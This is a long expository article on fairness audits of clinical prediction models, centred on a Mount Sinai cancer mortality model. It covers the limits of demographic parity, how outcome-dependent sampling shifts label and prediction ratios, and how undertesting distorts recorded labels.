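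Bargh and colleagues give the example of a bank that preselects mortgage applicants, where 33 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other would repay on time. With a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.3 in both groups, the bank preselects 43 per cent of the first group and 34 per cent of the second. To preselect 30 per cent of each group while keeping the true positive rates at 0.7, it needs a false positive rate of 0.10 in the first group and 0.26 in the second. Bargh and colleagues recommend that auditors check for unequal base rates before relying on parity.

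Parity also limits accuracy when base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a model making yes-or-no predictions satisfies demographic parity, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the gap in base rates. If a model flags 12 per cent of a group in which 15 per cent die, for example, it must be wrong about at least 3 per cent of the group. Demographic parity requires the flagged share to be the same in both groups, so when their death rates differ, it can match at most one of them.

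At Mount Sinai that gap is 4.7 percentage points. The model was wrong about 31 per cent of Black patients and 29 per cent of White patients, so it was far from the limit. A model with this many errors can come close to parity without losing accuracy, but a much more accurate model could not.

### A perfect model would fail the audit

The label ratio for Black and White patients is 0.148 / 0.100, or 1.47 when calculated from the unrounded rates. A model that flagged exactly the people who went on to die would have the same prediction ratio, so it would fail the 80 per cent threshold. It would fail in three of the six comparisons, all involving Black patients, who had the highest death rate.

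The next table applies the identity to five models that differ only in accuracy. Each has the same error rates in both groups, so all five satisfy equalised odds exactly.

| Model | True positive rate | False positive rate | Black patients flagged | White patients flagged | Prediction ratio | Within 0.80 to 1.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.00 | 14.8% | 10.0% | 1.47 | No |
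| Few false alarms | 0.71 | 0.05 | 14.8% | 11.6% | 1.27 | No |
| Some false alarms | 0.71 | 0.10 | 19.0% | 16.1% | 1.18 | Yes |
| Mount Sinai's overall error rates | 0.71 | 0.29 | 35.2% | 33.2% | 1.06 | Yes |
| Random choice | 0.71 | 0.71 | 71.0% | 71.0% | 1.00 | Yes |

The model with few false alarms identifies as many of the patients who die as the Mount Sinai model does, and it would wrongly flag about 9,200 fewer survivors across the whole test set. Yet it would fail the audit, while the Mount Sinai model passes and the model that picks patients at random gets a perfect score.

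With these death rates and equal error rates, a maximum ratio of 1.25 limits how accurate a model can be. A model passes only if it is less than about 12 times as likely to flag a patient who will die as one who will survive. The Mount Sinai model is about 2.4 times as likely, well below that limit.

The developers of a perfect model could lower its ratio for Black and White patients to 1.25 by making it less accurate, so that it missed about 180 of the 1,209 Black patients who died or flagged about 400 White patients who survived. The extra flags might help White survivors who had been putting off the conversation, but otherwise neither change would help anyone. The model would also still fail the comparison between Black and Asian patients.

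*Algorithmic fairness*, an article on regulation, argues, in a related objection, that proposed AI laws leave out the step in which a defendant can justify a difference. It adds that strict reliance on parity would condemn many algorithms that are acceptable by common sense.

The label ratio of 1.47 may itself be unjust, as Ganta and colleagues suggest when they mention access to care and structural racism. But a patient who is about to die needs the conversation whatever the cause, and a model that flagged fewer Black patients would not prevent any deaths. Death is also a more reliable label than a diagnosis, although the death index that Ganta and colleagues used lags behind events and varies in accuracy for minority patients.

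### Where the 1.18 comes from

The model flagged 37.9 per cent of Black patients and 32.2 per cent of White patients, a gap of 5.7 percentage points. The identity allows us to divide this gap by source:

| Source of the gap | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Higher death rate among Black patients | (0.148 − 0.100) × (0.70 − 0.28) | 2.0 |
| Higher false positive rate (0.32 against 0.28) | 0.852 × 0.04 | 3.4 |
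| Higher true positive rate (0.72 against 0.70) | 0.148 × 0.02 | 0.3 |

Roughly a third of the gap comes from base rates and 60 per cent from unequal false positive rates. If the model's error rates had been the same for everyone as for the White group, the ratio would have been 1.06 instead of 1.18. The split depends a little on which group's rates we start from, and more on rounding, since the published rates have only two decimal places. A true difference in false positive rates of 3 to 5 points would contribute about 2.6 to 4.3 points to the gap.

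A difference of 4 points means that the model flagged about 280 more Black survivors than it would have at the White false positive rate. This isn't necessarily a defect, because when a group has a higher death rate, more of its survivors will usually have been at high risk of dying, and a model that estimates risk equally well in both groups will tend to flag more of them. This is one form of the conflict between equalised odds and calibration. Still, anyone looking for bias would want to examine these extra flags, which a ratio of 1.18 doesn't reveal.

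A very different model could produce the same ratio. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, report a randomised University of Pennsylvania trial of a model with the same purpose. It flagged 2,261 of 20,506 patients, including 795 of the 1,417 who died by the end of follow-up, so its true positive rate was about 0.56 and its false positive rate about 0.08. These figures are only roughly comparable with Mount Sinai's, because they cover the length of the trial rather than a fixed 180 days. If a model had those error rates for both Black and White patients at Mount Sinai, its prediction ratio would also be 1.18, and the whole departure from 1 would come from the difference in death rates between the two groups.

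The Mount Sinai model flagged so many survivors largely because of its cut-off between high and low risk. Its sensitivity and its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged) were both 0.71. In *Improving serious illness conversations in oncology*, Parchure, Vargas and colleagues describe a companion model from the same group that adds information from doctors' notes. They report a cut-off of 0.44 because it gave a "balanced" sensitivity of 0.70 and specificity of 0.71. Survivors outnumbered deaths by eight to one in the test set, so the audited model flagged about 11,200 people who lived and 3,400 who died. Ganta and colleagues had also removed surplus survivors from the training data until the two outcomes were equally common, which may have pushed risk estimates upwards.

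### The defence of the audit

Ganta and colleagues have a reasonable answer to much of this. A flag leads to a discussion of the patient's goals, and they argue that a false positive does little harm because the intervention is "merely a conversation". Missing a patient who is about to die is worse, since that patient may lose the chance to shape their final care. They therefore prioritised equal opportunity over equalised odds. The model did well on that test, as it flagged 72 per cent of the Black patients who died and 70 per cent of the White patients who died. Clinicians could also start the conversation with patients the model had not flagged.

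The Pennsylvania trial supports the claim that such prompts are mostly safe. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020), which presents the trial's first results, reports no adverse events among 14,607 patients. It also cites an earlier trial in which giving clinicians a guide to these conversations eased patients' anxiety and depression.

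Clinicians at Mount Sinai were less sure that a conversation is harmless. Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues (2025), in *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)*, interviewed 19 oncologists, nurses and social workers about the model, by then named ALERT. Most welcomed it, but some worried that a prediction of death would distress patients who were not ready for it. One oncologist described the peacefulness that can come with decline and said, "I don't want to disturb the peace." A patient who was going to live would have been distressed for no purpose. Even a small average harm could add up across the 11,200 survivors flagged, though this doesn't defeat the defence.

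The evidence on equal opportunity also has a weakness. For patients who died, Ganta and colleagues built the records from the last 30 days of life, to make the two outcomes easier to tell apart. In a clinic, the prompt should come months earlier, when the signs are fainter. If the test records were built the same way, as the description suggests, the model will probably find fewer than 70 per cent of dying patients in practice. Nobody can tell from this audit whether the drop would be the same for Black and White patients.

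The audit also leaves the question of alert fatigue open. Ganta and colleagues worry that clinicians could come to ignore flags for a group with a higher false positive rate. But clinicians who follow up the flags see what share were wrong, which depends on the positive predictive value. About 72 per cent of flagged Black patients survived, compared with 79 per cent of flagged White patients, so flags for Black patients were right more often despite that group's higher false positive rate. If clinicians do start to ignore flags, they seem more likely to ignore them for all patients.

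A flag prompts a conversation with the patient but does not guarantee one. Ganta, Lehrman and colleagues piloted an earlier Mount Sinai model, which predicted death within 30 days, in a clinic for chest cancers. Oncologists agreed with 48 of its 94 flags, and 28 of those patients had the conversation. In the Pennsylvania trial, the intervention raised the rate of conversations from 3.4 to 13.5 per cent of visits by high-risk patients, and the effect did not differ significantly by race. Comparing the effect on conversations by race at Mount Sinai would be more informative than any ratio of flags. Ganta and colleagues planned to follow flagged patients' use of care on a dashboard, but in March 2025 Krishnamurthy and colleagues still described the model's introduction as a future step.

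Results for a broad group can also hide differences within it. Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, audited two mortality models at Stanford that serve the same purpose. They compared error rates and calibration between groups, using doctors' expectations of who might die as the outcome. Both models were less sensitive for Hispanic or Latino men whose recorded race was "Other". At Mount Sinai, 19 per cent of patients were in the "other or unknown" group, so that group's respectable average could hide a similar problem.

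Some patients may never get a score. Piscitello, Schell and Schenker, in *Equity in using artificial intelligence mortality predictions to target goals of care*, studied a hospital where a different model gave no score to patients with too little data. Of the unscored patients, 29 per cent were non-White, compared with 13 per cent of those whose scores showed elevated risk. Among similarly ill patients, those with an elevated score had about twice the odds of a documented goals-of-care conversation. The Mount Sinai model avoids missing scores by filling each gap in a patient's data with the median value for all patients. A very ill person who has had few tests may then look much like an average patient, and the model may not flag them.

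## What happens to the ratio when patients are sampled unevenly by outcome

Ganta and colleagues tested their model on a random 30 per cent of eligible patients, so the death rates in their test set reflect those among the cancer patients Mount Sinai treats. But in many health data sets, a person's chance of being included depends on whether they have the illness, which statisticians call outcome-dependent sampling. Such sampling can move the label ratio and the prediction ratio into or out of the 0.80 to 1.25 range even when the patient population and the model stay the same.

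### Why health data are rarely random samples

Recruiting people at random to study a rare disease would yield very few cases. Case-control studies avoid this by recruiting people who already have the disease and a chosen number who do not. Researchers often pair the two groups one to one, according to *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package*, so half the sample has the disease, however rare it is.

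Referral centres unintentionally produce a similar imbalance. *A New Inverse Probability of Selection Weighted Cox Model* (Arntzen, Fiocco and colleagues, 2025) describes how clinical genetics centres find carriers of rare mutations that cause cancer. A centre first tests someone who developed cancer young and has a family history of it. If that person carries a mutation, the centre invites the relatives for testing. Cancer, especially at young ages, is therefore more common in the resulting samples than among all carriers of the mutation.

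Developers may also deliberately sample patients unevenly by outcome before training a model. If 3 per cent of people break a hip, a model that predicts no fractures is useless but right 97 per cent of the time, and many algorithms will drift towards that prediction. To avoid this, *Osteoporotic hip fracture prediction from risk factors available in administrative claims data* discarded people without fractures from the training data until there were three fractures for every seven people without one.

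The bias in volunteer data sets is less predictable. UK Biobank, a large research cohort, invited nine million people, and 5.5 per cent joined. *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* describes those who joined as healthier and better educated than the population.

### The base rate in a sample

Let p be a group's true base rate. Let s₁ be the probability that the data include an ill member of the group, and s₀ the probability that they include a healthy member. Then:

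Sampled base rate = p × s₁ / (p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀)

The result depends only on the relative inclusion r = s₁ / s₀. If r is 1, the sampled base rate is correct apart from chance, even if the data include only a small fraction of the group. If r is 4, ill people are four times as likely to be in the data as healthy people, and the odds of illness in the sample are four times the true odds. (The odds are the number of ill people divided by the number of healthy people.)

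For two groups, the label ratio becomes:

Sampled label ratio = true label ratio × [r(B) / r(A)] × [1 + p(A) × (r(A) − 1)] / [1 + p(B) × (r(B) − 1)]

### Sampling that depends on the outcome alone

If r is the same in both groups, sampling multiplies both groups' odds of illness by the same number, so the odds ratio between the groups doesn't change. The label ratio does change, approaching 1 as r increases, because both sampled base rates approach 100 per cent.

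The cancer data show how large this effect can be. Ganta and colleagues balanced deaths and survivals only in their training data, so their published audit is not affected. But suppose an analyst also balanced the test set, discarding survivors at random, regardless of race, until deaths and survivals were equal. About one survivor in eight would remain, or roughly 869 of the 6,971 Black survivors and 2,533 of the 20,312 White survivors. The analyst would keep all 1,209 deaths among Black patients and all 2,268 among White patients. The table also shows two milder versions of this balancing.

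| Survivors kept per death, all patients | Death rate, Black patients | Death rate, White patients | Label ratio for death | Label ratio for survival | Odds ratio for death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (everyone) | 14.8% | 10.0% | 1.47 | 0.95 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 25.8% | 18.3% | 1.41 | 0.91 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 41.0% | 30.9% | 1.33 | 0.85 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 58.2% | 47.2% | 1.23 | 0.79 | 1.55 |

The analyst has only discarded records, yet the label ratio for death falls from 1.47 to 1.23, which is inside the range of 0.80 to 1.25. But the difference between the death rates grows from 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. The ratio for survival also moves away from parity, from well inside the range to just outside it, so the verdict again depends on which outcome the analyst calls positive.

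### Sampling that differs between groups

Case-control researchers often match controls to cases on characteristics such as age or sex. If they recruit one healthy woman for every ill woman and one healthy man for every ill man, half of each sex in the sample is ill. The label ratio for sex is then 1, even if the disease is ten times as common in women.

Referral can also create a difference where none exists. When the outcome is rare, the sampled label ratio is close to the true ratio multiplied by r(B) / r(A). Suppose 1 per cent of each group is ill, and a specialist clinic is four times as likely to see an ill person as a healthy one in group A, but equally likely to see either in group B. The clinic's data will have a label ratio of about 0.26.

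Hinnefeld and Mammo (2018), in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, tested how fairness metrics respond to this kind of sampling, using non-medical data on 129,993 US citizens. Each citizen had a score between 0 and 1 for their estimated likelihood of signing up for a state agency's services, and they treated a score of at least 0.5 as a true sign-up. On this definition, 12.2 per cent of Black citizens and 54.1 per cent of White citizens counted as sign-ups.

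They made two base data sets. For Experiment A, they took only the White citizens and assigned race labels at random, so the two "races" had the same base rate. For Experiment B, they used the original data. They then introduced two kinds of bias, separately and together:

- For sample bias, they included "White" citizens with a probability of 0.8 if the score was at least 0.5 and 0.2 if it was lower. They included all "Black" citizens.
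- For label bias, they counted "White" citizens as positive from a score of 0.3, but "Black" citizens only from 0.7.

In Experiment A, the sample bias raises the "White" base rate from 54.1 to 82.5 per cent and leaves the "Black" rate at 54.1 per cent. The label ratio falls from 1 to about 0.66, well below the four-fifths threshold, even though the researchers assigned race at random.

Hinnefeld and Mammo trained a logistic regression on each version and calculated six metrics: disparate impact, normalised mutual information (how much a prediction reveals about a person's race), and the gaps in true positive rates, false positive rates, average predictions and average prediction errors. When base rates were equal, the metrics worked fairly well. All six showed the least bias for the unaltered data, and five showed the most for the data with both biases.

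With unequal base rates, all six metrics showed substantial bias in the unaltered data. This was inevitable for disparate impact, since the label ratio was already 0.22. Most of the metrics barely changed when the researchers added label bias, probably because the biased labels created a difference in base rates in Experiment A, which the metrics detected, but only enlarged an existing difference in Experiment B.

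The "truth" in this experiment came from an earlier model's scores, and the biases were cruder than most real ones. Still, an analyst with a single real data set has a harder task than Hinnefeld and Mammo, who could compare each result with an unbiased version. They call disparate impact "particularly ill-suited" to data in which base rates truly differ.

### What survives when the model stays fixed

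When patients are sampled by group and outcome, the ill patients from group A who remain are still a random selection of all ill patients in group A, so a fixed model flags the same share of them, apart from chance. The same is true of the healthy patients. The sampling therefore doesn't change the true and false positive rates, or whether the model satisfies equalised odds. The flagged rate and the positive predictive value also depend on the base rate, so they change with it.

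*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) proves this for any change in base rates that leaves the distribution of patients' features unchanged within each group and outcome. *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* (Biswas and Mukherjee, 2020) had described the same kind of change as a threat to fair predictions. In Asiaee and Aryan's simulation, the gap in equalised odds stayed near 0.03 however far the base rates moved, while the gap in flagged rates grew from almost nothing to more than 0.2. They also prove that an informative model cannot satisfy demographic parity at two different sets of base rates unless the two sets are related in a particular way.

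Sampling patients unevenly by outcome can affect an audit, as the two models from the example of a thousand patients per group show. Suppose researchers draw a matched case-control sample from those patients, with one healthy person for each ill person in the same group.

| | Equal-errors model, all patients | Equal-errors model, matched sample | Equal-flags model, all patients | Equal-flags model, matched sample |
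|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, A and B | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.60 and 0.90 | 0.60 and 0.90 |
| False positive rate, A and B | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.06 and 0.09 | 0.06 and 0.09 |
| Positive predictive value, A and B | 0.67 and 0.47 | 0.89 and 0.89 | 0.71 and 0.53 | 0.91 and 0.91 |
| Prediction ratio, B to A | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.49 |

Matching reverses which model shows parity. In the matched sample, the equal-errors model has perfect parity, while the equal-flags model has a ratio of 1.49. Matching also distorts the predictive values. Under the equal-errors model, a flagged patient in group B appears to have an 89 per cent chance of being ill, but the true figure is 47 per cent.

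Sampling by outcome alone distorts the ratio less, but it can still change whether a model passes. The hypothetical model with few false alarms failed the Mount Sinai threshold with a ratio of 1.27, but in the balanced cancer data its ratio would be 1.20 and it would pass.

### Stable on average, but noisy

*Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to reach the opposite conclusion. It recommends demographic parity as one of the most reliable measures when one outcome is rare, and warns against equal opportunity when there are few positive cases.

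They studied a different kind of stability. They listed every way to fill in the two groups' tables of true and false positives and negatives for 56 people, more than 553 million combinations, and looked at how six fairness measures were distributed across them. If only two of the 56 people are ill, the difference in true positive rates is −1, 0 or 1, or undefined if both ill people belong to the same group. The difference in flagged rates can still take many values, because everyone counts towards it. Differences in positive predictive value were the least stable.

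This analysis treats all the combinations as equally likely, including those from very bad models. But the researchers found the same pattern when they trained six kinds of classifier on samples of 1,100 people from US census data. Each sample had the same share of positives among women as among men, so its label ratio was 1. Under-representing a group within one outcome distorts the ratio most, but the researchers left that case for later work.

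With thousands of cases in each group, an auditor can trust the true positive rate from an unevenly sampled data set, but not the flagged rate. With only five cases in a group, the true positive rate is too noisy to support a conclusion. The flagged rate is more precise, but it may reflect the mix of outcomes in the sample rather than in the patient population.

### When the protection ends

Sampling patients unevenly by outcome leaves error rates unchanged only if the model stays the same. A model retrained on the sample learns the sample's base rates, which shifts its risk estimates and changes which patients reach a fixed threshold.

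Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, trained models on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients, with and without first balancing the outcomes one to one. Balancing did not generally improve how well the models ranked patients, and it often worsened their calibration. In one data set, where 4 per cent of people had undiagnosed type 2 diabetes, the main model had an AUC of 0.83 whether or not the researchers first discarded healthy people to balance the outcomes. After balancing, people to whom the model gave a 50 per cent risk had a true risk of about 3 per cent.

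The same arithmetic applies to any balanced training set. Mount Sinai had about eight survivors for every death, so balancing should multiply the estimated odds of death by about eight. A patient whose true risk is 10 per cent would then get an estimate of about 47 per cent. If clinicians kept a threshold of 10 per cent, the model would flag everyone with a true risk above about 1.4 per cent. It might then flag most patients in every group, which would move the prediction ratio towards 1 without making the model fairer.

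Developers can correct a uniform shift by moving the threshold, and Andersen and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold of a model trained on the original data instead of balancing the data. A shift that differs between groups is harder to correct because no single threshold can undo it. For example, with the inclusion rates that Hinnefeld and Mammo used, a retrained model that could identify race would raise a White citizen's estimate from 50 to 80 per cent and leave a Black citizen's at 50.

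Removing race or sex from the inputs may not help either. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, found that a model could tell men from women almost perfectly using only chest X-rays (AUC 0.998). They introduced known biases into the training data from seven data sets, trained classifiers on it, and tested them on data without those biases. In one set of experiments they removed members of the disadvantaged group at random, and in another they changed some of that group's positive labels to negative.

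| Gap in true positive rates, by share of records altered | None | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, women removed | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Chest X-rays, women's positive labels changed | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Skin images, patients with dark skin removed | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Skin images, positive labels changed for dark skin | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

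Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers worry too much about under-representation in training data and too little about wrong labels. Their results don't show that uneven sampling is harmless, because they removed women regardless of diagnosis, which kept r at 1 and left the base rate among the remaining women unchanged. They did not test removing only the ill women, which would have lowered that base rate, as changing those women's labels did. Changed labels are probably worse, because they give the model examples of ill women marked as healthy. Hospitals can create such labels by accident when they record untested patients as negative.

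The study also suggests that when a fifth of a group's positive labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the group out of training. The medical results only weakly support this. Leaving out patients with dark skin narrowed the gap by 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and leaving out women widened it by 0.03.

Sampling that depends on patients' features can also distort error rates, even if the model is fixed. Suppose a model detects 90 per cent of severe cases and 50 per cent of mild ones, and half of all cases are severe. Its true positive rate is 0.70. If a referral centre sees every severe case from group A but only a quarter of the mild ones, the model's measured true positive rate in that group will be 0.82. If group B's cases are sampled regardless of severity, the audit will show a gap of 12 percentage points for a model that works equally well in both groups.

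### Weighting a sample back to the population

Analysts can correct for outcome-dependent sampling by weighting each person by one divided by their probability of inclusion. In the balanced cancer data, each remaining survivor would count as about eight people and each death as one, which brings the label ratio back to 1.47. *Estimating risk ratio from any standard epidemiological design by doubling the cases* describes a case-control sample drawn from a known cohort as "intentionally missing" data that such weights can reconstruct. If the researchers matched controls to cases, they need the sampling fraction for each matched category.

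Nobody knows the probability that a referral centre included a given patient, so analysts infer it from outside figures. Arntzen and colleagues use population cancer rates by age. Within each age band, people who did not develop cancer keep a weight of 1, and those who did are weighted so that the ratio between the two groups matches the population's. An older method could produce negative weights in age bands where the centre had not over-recruited cancer cases, and theirs avoids this. It still assumes that, among people who developed cancer at the same age, the centre's selection did not depend on the genetic variants under study.

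A single population base rate is enough to compare two groups only if r is the same in both. Otherwise, analysts need the true base rate in each group, and dividing one by the other gives the label ratio directly. Weights built from those rates can then correct the prediction ratio and predictive values, but they add no information about the label ratio.

There is a way to estimate the missing base rates if the model is already running in the target population. A group's flagged rate depends on its base rate and the model's error rates, so an analyst can solve for the base rate:

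Base rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The error rates can be estimated from an unevenly sampled data set, because sampling by outcome doesn't change them. The equal-errors model flags 24 per cent of group A and 17 per cent of group B. Combined with the error rates, these figures give the correct base rates of 20 and 10 per cent. Asiaee and Aryan prove that estimates of this kind become accurate with enough data if features are stable within each group and outcome. But small errors in the error rates matter a lot. If the false positive rate in group B were really 0.12 instead of 0.10, the true base rate would be about 7 per cent, and the label ratio would be 0.37 instead of 0.50.

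Volunteer cohorts require more guesswork, because people join for many reasons. If researchers know how often different groups accepted the invitation, they can use those rates. Otherwise, as *Bias due to differential participation in case-control studies* explains, they need reference data on the population. Kambara, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Representativeness in the All of Us Cohort Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, compared 310,533 volunteers in a US research programme with respondents to a national health survey. They built weights from ten characteristics, including age, race, education, insurance and self-rated health.

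The weights brought the relationships among those ten characteristics much closer to the survey's, but that is a lenient test because the researchers built the weights from the same characteristics. The cohort also has higher rates of many diseases than the US population, and weights based on ten characteristics may not correct those rates equally well in every group. The survey has gaps too, with an interview response rate of only 34.6 per cent in its latest round.

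Weights can also make estimates unstable. In UK Biobank, weights based on 14 characteristics ranged from 0.02 to 50, according to *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*. A participant with the highest weight counts as much as 2,500 participants with the lowest, so a few people from a small group could largely determine its weighted ratio.

Reweighing, a technique for training fairer models, uses weights for a different purpose, which is to make group and outcome statistically independent. The weighted label ratio is therefore 1 whatever the true ratio is. That is reasonable if the recorded difference between the groups comes entirely from biased sampling or labels. If the illness is in fact more common in one group, reweighing makes the data less like the population. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) analyses sampling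 and label bias theoretically and shows that minimising a fairness measure does not always produce the fairest possible distribution.

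## Untested patients who are recorded as healthy

Weighting a sample back to the population helps only if the data record the right outcome for each patient. Medical records often contain the wrong one, because many diagnoses require a test that a clinician must decide to order. Developers who train models on these records commonly label untested patients as negative. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, note that many models of sepsis and hospital infections rely on this assumption. One reason to make this assumption is that a model trained only on tested patients, often a small minority, may not be reliable for anyone else.

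Clinicians do not test every group equally. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens cite lower rates of colon cancer screening among Black patients and biased cardiac evaluations of women. They call any difference in testing rates between groups disparate censorship, because the true state of more patients is unknown (censored) in the group that clinicians test less.

### How testing rates enter the label ratio

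Let Y* be a patient's true state (1 if ill), T whether a clinician tested them (1 if so) and Y the recorded label. If the test is perfect:

Y = Y* × T

Only patients who have both the illness and the test count as ill. A group's recorded base rate is therefore its true base rate times the share of its ill patients whom clinicians tested, and:

Label ratio = true ratio of base rates × (share of ill patients tested in B / share of ill patients tested in A)

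Suppose clinicians test 80 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B, regardless of who is ill. The table shows what the records would contain for 1,000 patients in each group, first if the illness is equally common in both groups and then if it is twice as common in B.

| | Equal illness, A | Equal illness, B | Unequal illness, A | Unequal illness, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True base rate | 20% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
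| Testing rate | 80% | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Ill patients recorded as ill | 160 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Ill patients recorded as healthy | 40 | 120 | 20 | 120 |
| Recorded base rate | 16% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The label ratio is 0.50 when the illness is equally common in both groups, which wrongly suggests a difference in illness between them. If the illness is twice as common in group B, the ratio is exactly 1.0, even though B has 120 undiagnosed patients and A has 20.

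Clinicians try to test the people who are likely to be ill, and if they did this perfectly, a low testing rate would do no harm. If they tested only 40 per cent of group B but included every ill patient, the group's records would be correct. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens therefore distinguish disparate censorship from undertesting, in which clinicians are less likely to test one group's patients than another's at the same level of risk. Undertesting can occur even when both groups are tested at the same overall rate, for example if one group is sicker and should be tested more.

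### Equalised odds on the recorded labels

Equalised odds allows for differences in illness between groups, but an auditor can calculate it only from recorded illness. The equal-errors model described earlier flags 80 per cent of ill patients and 10 per cent of healthy ones in both groups. A record-matching model, by contrast, has learned to flag exactly the patients whom the records list as ill.

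| | True positive rate, A and B | True positive rate on recorded labels | False positive rate, A and B | False positive rate on recorded labels | Prediction ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal illness, equal-errors model | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.13 and 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Equal illness, record-matching model | 0.80 and 0.40 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.50 |
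| Unequal illness, equal-errors model | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.12 and 0.19 | 1.41 |
| Unequal illness, record-matching model | 0.80 and 0.40 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1.00 |

The record-matching model misses 120 of the 200 ill patients in group B. Nobody tested those 120, so the audit counts them as correct negatives, and the model appears to satisfy equalised odds perfectly. The equal-errors model actually satisfies equalised odds, but it appears to raise more false alarms in B. Of its 176 apparent false alarms there, 96 are ill patients whom clinicians never tested. A developer who tried to close this gap would flag fewer people in the group that already has the most undiagnosed illness.

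*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that analysts can still estimate demographic parity directly when labels are missing. Parity distinguishes the good model from the bad one in the equal-illness example, where their prediction ratios are 1.00 and 0.50. But it fails in the unequal-illness example, where the record-matching model has perfect parity and the equal-errors model's ratio falls outside the range of 0.80 to 1.25.

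The recorded true positive rates of the equal-errors model are correct only because the examples assume that clinicians ignore symptoms when deciding whom to test. In practice, clinicians are more likely to test ill people who have obvious symptoms. A model also detects these people easily, so the recorded rate will tend to be too high.

### When undertesting makes a model unequal

A model trained on such labels sometimes performs worse for the undertested group, but not always. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens studied when this happens, using the gap between the groups' AUCs and a similar measure that compares ill patients in one group with healthy patients in the other.

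If both groups have the same mix of features and the same risk for any given features, the features don't distinguish the groups, and a model performs equally well in both. In the equal-illness example, a model could flag both groups at the same rate even if the label ratio in its training data were 0.50. The missing diagnoses would still lower its risk estimates in both groups.

The groups may instead differ in features such as age, while patients with the same features have the same risk. In this case, the researchers proved that the gap disappears with enough data if only the lower-risk group faces a stricter standard for testing. In their simulation, patients had ten features and were ill if a score based on those features reached 5. The researchers raised the score needed for a test from 5 to 7 in one group at a time. The gaps widened steadily as clinicians tested fewer patients in the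 high-risk group. Undertesting the low-risk group produced an AUC gap of at most 0.01, even when clinicians missed nearly all of its ill patients, because most ill patients were in the other group and were still labeled correctly.

The same features can also indicate different risks in different groups. Heart attack symptoms, for example, may differ between women and men. Here the gap disappears if clinicians weight the symptoms correctly relative to one another within each group, even if they require too many symptoms before testing. The gaps widened as the researchers made the clinicians' idea of the disease less accurate for one group.

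These proofs assume that features fully determine illness and that clinicians apply sharp thresholds. The researchers concede that these assumptions may hold only in part. The results also concern only ranking, so a model with a small AUC gap may still underestimate risk in the undertested group.

### How large the testing gaps are

The 2022 study also looked for disparate censorship in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of records from a Boston hospital, with 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Black patients were less likely to be given blood counts, metabolic panels, blood cultures, chest X-rays and some other tests. These raw gaps could partly reflect differences in age or illness.

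Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, followed this up in emergency departments at the same hospital and one in Michigan. They paired visits by Black and White patients who had the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score. Excluding visits without a match left about half of Black patients' visits in Boston, where the gap in blood count testing shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7.

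| Test, matched visits in Boston | White patients | Black patients | Ratio, Black to White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 0.97 |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | 0.98 |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.92 |
| Troponin (a sign of heart damage) | 17.2% | 19.3% | 1.12 |

The Michigan results were similar. If clinicians were as likely to leave ill patients untested as healthy ones, none of these gaps could move a label ratio of 1 outside the range of 0.80 to 1.25. But the ratio depends on the testing rate among the ill, which nobody can observe here. Suppose 2 per cent of each group had a bloodstream infection, clinicians tested every infected White patient, and the 0.9-point gap in blood cultures consisted entirely of infected Black patients who went untested. The records would then show rates of 2.0 and 1.1 per cent, a ratio of 0.55. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues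 caution that they cannot tell whether clinicians tested one group too little or the other too much.

Raw gaps are larger in national data. Zhang, Ling and colleagues analysed 13,115 adult visits from a 2021 US survey in *Predicting Laboratory Test Ordering in Emergency Departments* (2026). Their counts imply that 62 per cent of White patients had at least one of 20 common laboratory tests, compared with 55 per cent of Black patients and 49 per cent of uninsured patients. They trained models to predict which patients would be tested. They suggest using the models to prompt clinicians to reconsider unnecessary orders, but warn that such models could reinforce inequities. A model that learned to expect fewer tests for uninsured patients might discourage tests that would correct their records.

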